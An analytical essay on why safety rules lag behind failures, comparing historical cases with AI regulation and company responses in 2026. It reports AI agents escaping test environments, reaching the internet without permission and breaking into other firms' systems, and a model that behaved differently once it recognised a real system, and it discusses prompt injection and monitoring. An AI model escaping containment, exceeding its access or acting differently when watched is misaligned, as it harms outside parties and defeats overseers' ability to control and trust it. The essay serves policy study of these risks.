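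The Commission has so far used the mildest of these powers. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both companies had briefed it before disclosing the incidents publicly. In October it sent them formal questions. According to Uuk, the questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

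On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Its sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would test the exemption. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent questions and was assessing the replies.

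### Company rules, August to November 2026

The developers changed their own rules much faster. On 18 August, four weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its test environments and monitoring. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the pause to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability.

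| Response | Date | Time since OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic halts its cybersecurity tests | 23 July 2026 | 2 days |
| OpenAI announces its training pause | 18 August 2026 | 28 days |
| OpenAI publishes its full report | 26 August 2026 | 36 days |
| Commission sends formal questions | October 2026 | More than 10 weeks |
| Commission opens a formal investigation | Not by 4 December 2026 | More than 19 weeks |

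OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, it announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a model must now pass one review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before release.

Anthropic took longer to slow down. In August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, it argued that it did not need a pause on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, and cited a 186-page risk report. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. He also said the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier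 model for research into greater capabilities.

Company rules can change this quickly because the same organisation discovers the failure, writes the rule and controls the computers it applies to. The company doesn't have to consult 20 countries or show that benefits exceed costs, and it can apply a new rule the same day to every model it is training. A regulator would also have struggled to write OpenAI's new controls in August, since only OpenAI knew in detail what had gone wrong.

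However, speed depends on whether the company wants to act. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's main safety framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it described were still theoretical. The company began rewriting it only after the incident.

The larger weakness is in outside checking. When Anthropic decided in August that its safeguards were good enough, no outside body had to agree. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its models' behaviour and publish their own report. This was valuable and went further than the Bureau of Ordnance did with its torpedo, but it came after the failure. European enforcement has the same problem. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, criticised the Act for basing its most demanding duties on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the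 EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

The rules are not permanent either. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and critics cited this decision in a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. Companies are under considerable pressure to relax rules because they compete with one another and safeguards are expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring alone adds a 20 per cent overhead in computing power, The Next Web reported, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

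The EU's code of practice could make some of these promises harder to abandon. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, committing to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Pandit suggests that regulators check whether the companies are keeping those commitments.

A company framework written to satisfy the law can have the same gap as the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company's practices matched the code and a Californian statute. It applies OpenAI's risk assessments to models the company has released, and to internal models only in some cases. Two days before the framework was published, according to OpenAI's later timeline, an agent in one of the company's internal training experiments had reached the internet without permission.

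## Why standards lag: causes the cases share

The table gives the five dates for all nine cases. Some dates are approximate because a case can involve several faults or a cause that investigators only partly understood.

| Case | First failure in service | Cause known | Remedy recommended | Rule adopted | In force across systems in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 torpedo (three faults) | Dec 1941 | Jun 1942 to Sep 1943 | Aug 1942 to Sep 1943 | Aug 1942 to Sep 1943 | Mar 1944 |
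| Patriot | Mar 2003 | Jul 2003 to Oct 2004 | Jul 2003 | Nov 2012 | Training incomplete in 2017 |
| Cockpit traffic displays | Long before 2008 | Long before 2008 | Feb 2008 | Not by early Dec 2026 | Proposed for end of 2031 |
| 737 MAX | Oct 2018 | Nov 2018, in part | Sep 2019 | Nov 2020, for the MAX only | Not for other airliners |
| Combustible cladding | Apr 1991 | 1994 | Dec 1999 | Nov 2018 | Incomplete in 2026 |
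| Welded steel frames | 1989 at the latest | 1994 | Jul 1994 | Sep 1994 | Not required in most cities in 2000 |
| Prompt injection | Sep 2022 | Sep 2022 | Mar 2025, in part | Dec 2025, in general terms | No, the standard is voluntary |
| Chatbots and self-harm | Mar 2023 (reported) | Aug 2025, in part | No clear date | May 2025 (New York) | Nov 2025 (New York) |
| AI agents in Europe | Dec 2025 | 2026, in part | 2026 | Not by early Dec 2026 | – |

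Most of the Navy's delay came before it knew what was wrong with the torpedo. For Patriot, the traffic displays, the 737 MAX and cladding, the longest delay came after a recognized authority had recommended a remedy, so more research into those failures probably would not have brought the rules much sooner. California's engineers overlooked laboratory warnings for two decades, changed the code for new buildings within months of the earthquake, and then left most existing frames alone.

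The AI cases vary more in where the delay occurs. For prompt injection, the longest delay has been in finding a remedy, since nobody has a complete one. New York passed a law on chatbots before OpenAI had publicly described how its safeguards weakened. It is too early to say which stage will take longest for agents, although the committees working on the European AI Act took almost three and a half years from the Commission's request to produce a first harmonised standard.

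### Delays before anyone accepts the fault

The Bureau of Ordnance designed the Mark 14 and also ruled on complaints about it. Boeing employees approved much of the MAX on the FAA's behalf. The officials responsible for England's cladding guidance advised ministers on a coroner's criticism of it. Each would have had to find fault with their own organisation's work. The dispute over traffic displays did not have this problem. The NTSB, which is independent, publicly called for the displays in 2008, but there was still no rule 18 years later. Independence helps to make a warning public but does much less to get a rule adopted.

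Several tests missed the same problems that the designers had missed. Newport's depth recorder had the same pressure error as the torpedo's depth gear. Laboratories bent small beams while builders welded large ones, and Class 0 tests left the edges of cladding panels unexposed. Boeing's simulator test moved the stabiliser without setting off the alarms that a faulty sensor would cause. A reassuring result from a test like this can be worse than no result, because it gives officials a reason to discount complaints from the field. Testing did not delay the traffic displays, since field trials had already shown that traffic alerts helped pilots.

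Organisations also blamed the people using the system. The Bureau blamed submarine crews, an Army board wanted to reprimand a Patriot officer, and Boeing's chief executive partly blamed pilots. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares past disasters with current AI practice, and recalls Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry's view that reckless drivers were to blame for crashes. It recommends assuming that operators acted in good faith on the information they had. That is a sensible starting point, but investigators must be free to abandon it, since bad welding did spoil some of the steel specimens. Organisations go wrong when they find a human error and stop looking. This did not happen with prompt injection, because Simon Willison and others located the problem in the technology within days.

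### Delays after the remedy is known

Cost held back the traffic displays, and a policy of cutting regulation discouraged British officials from clarifying the cladding guidance. *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, examines recommendations on which the NTSB had graded the FAA's response unacceptable. The correspondence on at least 29 of them referred to cost-benefit analysis, and the correspondence on 90 contained the word "cost". These mentions do not prove that cost decided the FAA's responses, but the pattern suggests that it played a part.

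In one of the disputed recommendations, made in 2016, the NTSB asked the FAA to require flight data recorders and monitoring on all charter and commuter flights. The board has repeated the recommendation five times, in response to later accidents that killed at least 19 people by Featherston and colleagues' count. Recorders mainly help prevent future accidents, so they might not have saved those people. Randy Babbitt, who ran the FAA from 2009 to 2011, defends the cost-benefit test as one of the system's protections, and accepts that such protections sometimes slow the agency down.

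A cheap rule can also be slow, as the FAA's 2024 rule on system safety assessments was.

Consensus procedures slowed the European AI standards, whose committee has members from more than 20 countries. At ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, for example, a draft needs the support of two thirds of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it. A draft that fails goes back to the committee. OpenAI needed no such vote and began tightening its own test rules within weeks. But the effect of consensus is easy to overstate, since ETSI's formal procedure took only three months.

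Exemptions for existing systems account for the longest delays. Britain's 1970 amendment exempted panel blocks that were already standing, and California's code change exempted old steel joints. The AI Act will let companies keep selling some older high-risk systems. Such exemptions exist partly because retrofits are expensive and partly because the owner may have followed every rule in force at the time. New York's chatbot law, however, applied to products already in use. Airworthiness directives also cover existing aircraft, which is why the FAA could act on the MAX within nine days.

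Even a written lesson may change little if nobody trains people in it or checks that they follow it. The Army accepted much of the criticism of Patriot but did not give crews enough time to become experts. British ministers told councils to appraise their panel blocks but never asked for the results. By contrast, no 737 MAX could carry passengers again until its operator had installed the new software and completed the other required work.

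### How long ordinary rules take

Audits of ordinary rule-making help to show how typical the delays in the nine cases are.

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examines all 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took an average of seven years and nine months from the first public sign of work to the final rule. The quickest took 15 months, and the slowest, on scaffolds, took 19 years.

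Experts and officials told GAO that the main causes of OSHA's delays were a growing number of required procedures, shifting priorities and unusually strict review by the courts. OSHA must show that a rule is technically and economically feasible in every industry it affects, which often requires visiting workplaces whose owners can refuse. The nine standards for which Congress or a court had set a timetable took about four years and seven months, roughly half as long as the rest. The deadlines may explain only part of the difference, because Congress also excused at least three of those standards from some procedures.

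Workers can die during such delays. According to a document from the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, federal accident investigators recommended a rule on combustible dust after a series of fatal explosions. Two years later, while OSHA was still working on the rule, an explosion at a sugar refinery in Georgia killed 14 workers.

The FAA often took longer to start making a rule than to finish it. Of 12 rule-makings that followed an NTSB recommendation, a third began at least five years after it, according to GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001). Once it had formally begun, the FAA took a median of about two and a half years to complete 29 significant rules between 1995 and 2000, though six of them took ten years or more. In 1998 it reformed its procedures and set a target of 450 days for producing a proposal. It would have met that target in 47 per cent of projects in the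 three years before the reforms, but met it in only 19 per cent in the three years after. GAO said this was because the reforms had not been fully implemented and managers had kept several layers of internal review.

The NTSB has reported that recipients have acted favourably on more than 80 per cent of the recommendations it has issued since 1967 across all forms of transport. The rate for recent aviation recommendations is lower so far. In *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, Roggow (2025) followed 187 of them issued from 2015 to 2019. By the end of January 2025, recipients had satisfied the NTSB on 80, or 43 per cent. The board had closed another 29 after judging the response unacceptable, and 69 were still open.

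In Roggow's figures, only 79 of the 187 recommendations had closed within 1,766 days, so the median time to closure, counting those still open, is at least 4.8 years. Urgent recommendations can move much faster. In 2018 the NTSB asked the FAA to ban open-door passenger flights that used harnesses people could not quickly release, and the FAA did so three days later.

The FAA is not unusually resistant to NTSB recommendations. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 60 open recommendations that received an unacceptable response from the FAA, and 62 that received one from the agency that regulates car safety.

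The available figures for international technical standards are planned times, and real projects can overrun. *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge, shows up to 36 months on ISO's default path and as little as nine months on the shortest. An older ISO planning chart allows 48 months for an extended project.

Military manuals are harder to generalise about. The Pacific Fleet issued its submarine manual about five months after the first corrected torpedoes went to sea, while the Pentagon took just over ten years to revise its directive on autonomous weapons. Two examples are too few to establish a typical lag, but they suggest that wartime pressure shortens it a good deal.

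By these standards, cladding and the traffic displays are extreme. Each took almost 19 years to get from a recommendation to a rule or, for the displays, only an agreement in principle. That is about as long as the slowest of OSHA's 58 standards took. The first AI rules look quick by comparison. ETSI adopted its standard a little over three years after Willison named prompt injection, and New York's governor signed the first chatbot law about 26 months after the first reported death. The comparison understates their speed, because the auditors started counting only when an agency began work. But ETSI's standard is voluntary and general, and a short law requiring "reasonable efforts" is much easier to write than a rule that must be feasible in every industry.

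### Four theories of failure to learn

In *Military Misfortunes* (1990), the historians Eliot Cohen and John Gooch argue that military disasters usually come from the way an organisation works, and seldom from one incompetent commander. One kind of disaster is a failure to learn, which they illustrate with the US Navy's struggle against German submarines in 1942. The Navy could draw on more than two years of British experience, but until it created the Tenth Fleet in May 1943, it had no organisation able to turn that experience into tactics and impose them on the fleet.

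The Mark 14 fits this account well. Captains knew early that something was wrong, but nothing required the Bureau to test what they reported. Patriot fits too, since the Army's personnel system kept reassigning soldiers before they became experts. The theory explains less well why one organisation learns some lessons and not others. For example, the same Bureau quickly corrected the older Mark 10 torpedo.

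The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters had been damaged on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage easier to accept, until the seals failed after a cold night. Vaughan called this growing acceptance the "normalization of deviance". People can drift into danger this way while following every procedure. Kroll and colleagues stress that she traced it to social, political and economic conditions as well as to engineering.

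Among the nine cases, the helicopter route near Washington most closely matches Vaughan's theory. Thousands of close encounters ended safely, and reviewers who were looking for broken rules found little to worry them. The theory explains the MAX less well, since the second known flight with the fault crashed. It also doesn't explain a delay that continues after officials agree there is a problem, as happened with the traffic displays.

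The engineer Henry Petroski thought that success causes failure. In *Design Paradigms* (1994) he built on a study by Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker of major bridge failures about 30 years apart: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940, and box-girder bridges in Wales and Australia in 1970. Engineers begin cautiously with a new design. As it succeeds, they make it longer, lighter or cheaper, and the people who remember its limits retire. Eventually somebody builds a version that fails because of an effect that was minor in earlier ones.

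The 30-year interval is doubtful, because it rests on five dates picked from a long history of bridge collapses. The mechanism is more convincing, because engineers did extend designs beyond the conditions in which they had worked. Builders stretched the welded steel joint from 8-inch beams to 36-inch ones, and Newport kept an exploder that had worked at 33.5 knots when its new torpedo ran at 46 knots. But forgetting cannot explain the cladding case, because the fires came every few years and one official, Brian Martin, worked on the guidance from 1999 until after the Grenfell fire.

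David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. This dilemma best explains the exemptions for existing buildings. Engineers could have redesigned a joint on paper in 1970, but by 1994 it was inside hundreds of occupied buildings.

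The dilemma explains much less about new systems. After 1999 the British government had the evidence on cladding and the power to change the guidance for new walls, but it waited 19 years to do so. A stricter rule for new walls would have been far cheaper than the later repairs. Together, the theories explain a good deal about why organisations are slow to see a fault but rather little about why they delay a remedy, which accounted for most of the lost time in several of these cases.

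### The case for waiting

A rule written soon after a failure can address the wrong cause. The year after the Knowsley Heights fire, new guidance strengthened the advice on cavity barriers but also gave the misleading Class 0 tests a larger role.

Rules adopted quickly can also cause deaths. After their first friendly-fire loss in 2003, Patriot crews adopted a standby arrangement that led to the second, because nobody had had time to work out how it would interact with the old orders.

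Early rules can also go unrevised. When Congress gave OSHA its powers in 1970, it told the agency to adopt existing consensus standards within two years and let it skip public comment. Workers got some protection quickly, but the law did not require OSHA to keep those standards up to date. GAO found that the vast majority had not changed since, despite decades of new machinery.

OSHA's fastest rule in the audit took 15 months and updated exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals at once in January 1989. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown for each substance that the risk was significant and the new limit feasible. Employers went back to the older limits. Such defeats can make a regulator slower. According to GAO, OSHA took seven years to issue a permanent standard on benzene after losing two court cases over its first attempts, and some experts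 thought such losses had left the agency apprehensive about setting standards.

GAO's audit is weak evidence that rules written more slowly are less likely to be reversed. It lists only one other standard as wholly invalidated, an ergonomics rule that OSHA spent more than eight years writing before Congress cancelled it. Four other standards took less than two years and survived at least in part. Waiting also helps only if somebody uses the time to learn. British officials got better evidence about cladding from BRE's 2001 tests, but they neither published it nor acted on it.

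The case for waiting is strongest when a rule would prescribe a particular fix, as in the Patriot and cladding examples. It is weaker when a rule would withdraw approval or demand evidence, as the code change after the Northridge earthquake did. Developers who preferred welded steel frames bore the cost of that change, but officials had not committed anyone to a wrong fix, and the profession could adopt proven joints as researchers found them.

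## Where the comparison between AI and older fields breaks down

Aircraft, buildings and torpedoes stay much the same for years after they enter service, and engineers can usually work out why one of them failed. Neither is reliably true of AI models. Some differences make AI harder to regulate, while others make it much easier to correct.

Comparing AI with an older field can be useful even when the two differ. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and found that many of the lessons don't depend on the two being alike. The comparison can also help by showing when a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would probably fail for AI.

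### Systems that keep changing

A building rule that arrives ten years late still protects people, because a tower block may stand for 60 years, but an AI rule that arrives two years late may describe a product nobody uses any more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that even an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and people find new uses for them. It proposes that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change.

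Rules can also measure a model at the wrong stage. The European AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> basic calculations. But a developer can make a trained model more capable by giving it tools, letting it reason for longer, or running it many times on the same problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustration in which a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> training calculations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10<sup>24</sup> when it makes many attempts. The second model's training would be a tenth of the European threshold.

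Exemptions for existing systems caused the longest delays in the historical cases, but they should matter less when AI companies replace their products every few months. Not every company will do this. A firm that sells recruitment software has little reason to replace an old model that still works, and the AI Act lets it keep selling an unchanged design.

Retrofitting can also be very fast, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once. OpenAI started withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update four days after release, whereas British councils and landlords have had more than half a century to strengthen their panel blocks. But OpenAI had distributed the faulty update the same way. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) count the distribution of updates as a hazard in itself, citing the security company CrowdStrike,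 whose faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

Developers also cannot update copies of a model that people have downloaded and run themselves. Anyone with such a copy can train it further and remove its built-in safeguards. Recalling the model would be harder than grounding an airliner, because nobody has a list of who owns the copies.

### Unknown causes, many uses and deliberate attacks

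After the Northridge earthquake, engineers could find the crack in a steel joint, explain it and move the stress elsewhere. AI developers often cannot trace a failure to a particular part of a model. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes to the form of a harmful request, with no change in meaning, switched leading language models between refusing and complying 5 to 20 per cent of the time. A developer who fixes a model's response to one wording therefore has limited reason to expect the fix to work for another wording, and even less reason to expect it to work in the next model.

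Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent decades assessing safety-critical software, describe how engineers traditionally make a system such as an autopilot safe:

1. Describe the environment in which the system will work.
2. State what the system must do.
3. Identify the hazards.
4. Set safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates.
5. Check that those requirements deal with every hazard.
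6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the finished system meets its specification and safety requirements.
8. Set out the argument and evidence that it is safe enough to use, known as an assurance case.

Systems based on machine learning are difficult to specify and verify because engineers don't know in enough detail how they work. Developers of general-purpose models also don't know where customers will use them, so they cannot describe the environment or list the hazards. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA certifies whole aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular aircraft.

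According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that a system met its requirements. The failures came from requirements that missed a hazard, such as the single faulty sensor on the 737 MAX. Writing requirements that cover the hazards has therefore caused the most trouble in aviation, and it is the part of the work that developers of general-purpose models are least able to do. However, a repair to one widely used model can improve every product built on it, while engineers had to redesign buildings one at a time.

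Another difference is that people deliberately try to fool AI agents. Engineers can treat a worn part or a gust of wind as a random event and estimate how often it will happen. An attacker looks for the inputs that work, however rare they are, and changes methods when a developer blocks them. Computer security is a better precedent here than building codes or aviation, though its slow response to SQL injection shows that it has long delays too.

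### Failures that appear in testing

AI developers can also provoke many failures before anyone is hurt. They can test a model in thousands of dangerous conversations or simulated break-ins in a day, and copy it so many teams can look for faults at once. British officials could not have tested cladding by burning thousands of tower blocks, although they could have learned much more from the few full-scale walls they did burn.

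One of the Anthropic models in the 2026 break-ins stopped when it recognised that a system was real, so a model's behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

The same incidents show that testing itself can harm outsiders. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring during training and evaluation, to catch models that might get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. The request is sensible because a rule that applies only after a model is released would miss such incidents.

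### Downer's argument about airliners

John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, offers a more basic reason to doubt that AI can copy aviation. There were 51 fatal commercial aircraft accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. In *Book Review*, his 2017 review of a study of how airlines learn from near misses, Downer notes that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 a year. The critical systems of modern airliners average more than a billion hours between catastrophic failures.

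Nobody can establish by testing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. As a rule of thumb, if a system has run without failing, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that its hourly failure rate is below three divided by the hours it has run. The test would therefore need 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, 208 years.

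Engineers rely partly on theories, models and calculations, which are always simpler than the world. Downer explains in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that each tenfold improvement in reliability means anticipating events that are ten times rarer, so it becomes more likely that engineers have missed something important. He calls the resulting failures "rational accidents" because they come from beliefs that were reasonable but wrong. His earlier paper, *Anatomy of a disaster* (2010), uses the 1988 failure of an Aloha Airlines fuselage to argue that some accidents are not foreseeable even in principle.

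In Downer's account, aircraft manufacturers reached today's reliability by learning from failures over several decades. They investigated accidents and close calls, accepted blame, and corrected what their tests had missed. They also kept the basic design stable, often delaying or giving up promising new materials and technologies, so that lessons from one aircraft still applied to the next. Regulators could support these practices but not fully enforce them. For example, they could demand more scrutiny of a new design than of a light modification, but could never perfectly define what counted as a light modification. According to the publisher's summary of Downer's *Rational Accidents*, these practices transfer to other technologies much less easily than people believe.

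According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that MCAS's successful use on a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX, although the two versions of the system differed in important ways. AI developers take a similar risk when they rely on an earlier model's good record, and the change between versions is usually much bigger.

If Downer is right, no test or audit could show that a new AI model is as reliable as an airliner, and adopting aviation's procedures would not produce the same results. Companies would have to keep AI out of jobs where a rare failure would be disastrous, back it up with simpler equipment that has a long record, or freeze one version for critical work and study it for years, forgoing better models in the meantime.

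AI systems accumulate operating hours much faster than aircraft. A million copies of a model, running continuously, would reach 3 billion hours in 125 days. But the copies share the same flaws, and a billion hours of homework help would be little evidence of how the model would run a power station. After 125 days, the developer may also be about to replace the model.

Downer's theory is hard to test because nobody can rerun the history of aviation with faster-changing designs. Radar, engines and pilot training also improved over the same decades, so it is difficult to say how much of the gain in safety came from stable designs. Most uses of AI don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, but even an ordinary chatbot can need a very low one if enough people use it. If 750,000 people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT, a dangerous answer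 to one in 10,000 of them would mean 75 dangerous answers a week.

### How each field collects its failures

Learning in aviation depends on people reporting mistakes that nobody else would notice. In the United States, pilots and controllers can send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before publishing anything. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report unintentional violations. The NTSB investigates accidents independently. Aviation had data on the dangerous helicopter route near Washington, although that case shows that collecting data is not enough if nobody looks for patterns in it.

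AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, and its best-known record of failures, the AI Incident Database, relies on voluntary reports. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes how people submit these reports, mostly from news stories, academic papers and official investigations. Editors then decide by hand whether each report concerns a new incident or one already listed. The version in the study had 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. Sorting by hand was becoming a bottleneck, so Russo and colleagues built software to suggest likely matches.

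Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises a Stanford report, gives 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. A separate OECD count reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026 and had recently averaged more than 300 a month. The OECD count for that one month exceeds the database's total for all of 2025, so the totals depend heavily on how each source defines and searches for incidents.

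Neither source shows whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The 55 per cent rise in the database could reflect more failures, wider use or more press attention, and nobody has a reliable count of AI use from which to calculate a failure rate. The database also omits failures that companies keep to themselves, and companies seem to be disclosing less. The average score on an index of AI developers' openness about their models fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

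Governments have started to make some reporting compulsory:

| System | Who reports | Compulsory | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation reporting system | Pilots, controllers and other staff | No | The public, without names |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | No | The public |
| European AI Act | Companies that provide or use high-risk systems | Yes | Authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, and the public | For developers | State officials |

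Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. In January 2026, *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, by Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, criticised the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that each incident is a single event caused by a single system. The paper cites Germany's fuel market, where pricing programs reacted to one another and prices rose without any agreement to raise them. The draft also gave users, researchers and whistleblowers no clear way to report incidents. Broader definitions would make it harder for a company to know when it must report, but letting outsiders report, as the paper requests, would not. Article 73 may produce few reports for some time anyway, since the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

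California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models. According to National Law Review, they must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. Penalties can reach $1 million. Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through a state website, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

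California's law requires reports of some AI equivalents of plane crashes but few equivalents of near misses, so it may miss many of the incidents from which others could learn most. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that critics want a lower reporting threshold that would cover cases like the summer's break-ins, which injured nobody.

The reports can also be very brief. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, the law requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The law also exempts these reports from public records requests, according to Sidley's copy. Confidentiality may encourage candour, as it does in aviation, but NASA publishes the substance of its reports so that others can use them.

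New York has a similar law with a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the laws in California and Illinois. All three combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California may soon go further, if its legislature approves a plan that Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended on 16 November 2026. The plan calls for wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout a model's development. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds that the state, not the companies, would set the baseline standards and could order a dangerous model shut down. After each shutdown, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance, according to *California proposes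 emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News). This would be the closest thing yet to an accident investigation for AI, but it would follow only the rare incidents that led to a shutdown, and the office would be examining an emergency that the state had helped to manage.

### Should AI borrow older safety standards?

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, argues that AI in safety-critical work should meet the engineering standards that already apply there. Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea that AI is so new that people must reinvent safety for it. They point out that a benchmark measures one component, while accidents often come from how people, software and organisations interact.

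The main difficulty is that older standards assume a system with a defined job. A general-purpose model has none, so its developer may be unable to comply. Khlaaf has suggested borrowing a practice from self-driving cars, in which the developer specifies the conditions under which the system may operate. If a developer can't specify those conditions for a model used in a hospital or a weapon, supporters can fairly say that the model shouldn't be used there. The approach helps much less with a chatbot that anyone can use to discuss anything.

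Kroll and colleagues also exclude risks from hypothetical future AI, because they think such scenarios distract from real systems. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it can rule out risks that later become real. A few years ago, a model breaking out of its test environment and into another company's systems would have sounded hypothetical.

Bloomfield and Rushby think that older methods carry over in part. If engineers cannot fully trust one component, they can add another that checks it, such as a simple "guard" that blocks dangerous commands. The company and government frameworks they had examined by late 2024 left out such methods and relied on weaker ones, such as testing for bad behaviour and then retraining the model. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to write full assurance cases, which outsiders can challenge.

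An assurance case is only as good as its list of hazards, and for a general-purpose model that list will be incomplete. A simple guard program can stop an agent from sending money to a stranger, but no such program can recognise every piece of harmful advice. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the traditional approach is difficult here. They propose leaving much of the hazard analysis to the companies that build specific products, with the model's developer supplying general evidence. This could work for an invoice-processing agent, provided the smaller company building it has the necessary skill and access.

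Levy and Perl want numerical limits for AI like those for aircraft systems under 14 CFR 25.1309. A public authority would first set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical tool would then estimate whether the AI system meets the limit, without examining its internal workings. The tool makes many small random changes to an input and records how confident the system is in its most likely wrong answer. From the spread of these scores, it calculates how often the system would choose a wrong answer. It repeats this for other inputs and averages the results. Levy and Perl demonstrate the idea on an automatic braking system.

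This would give developers and regulators something much firmer than the AI Act's "appropriate" level of accuracy. But Levy and Perl bound the error of that average with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires far more samples as the margin of error shrinks. Under the standard formula, about 18,000 samples are enough to estimate a failure rate to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, but getting within one in a billion would take nearly 2 billion billion. The tool also assumes random errors, so its certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that its statistical assumptions don't always hold, for example when language models read text with typing errors. Numerical limits therefore seem practical for narrow systems and modest targets, but could give false confidence in an AI agent that reads strangers' emails.

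Others think it is too early for detailed binding standards. Singer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while late ones leave people exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to address both risks, because it lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence that can inform later rules. President Trump opposes regulation more strongly and wants to speed up AI development because of competition from China.

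A practical weakness of the evidence-gathering approach is that SB 53 requires rather little evidence. The public learned of the 2026 break-ins from the companies involved. Singer and colleagues agree that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and they describe the law as a first step. The law did give the state definitions, a reporting office and a model for other states to copy.

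Newsom's position has shifted as the evidence has grown. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Two years later, after the break-ins, his administration recommended both.
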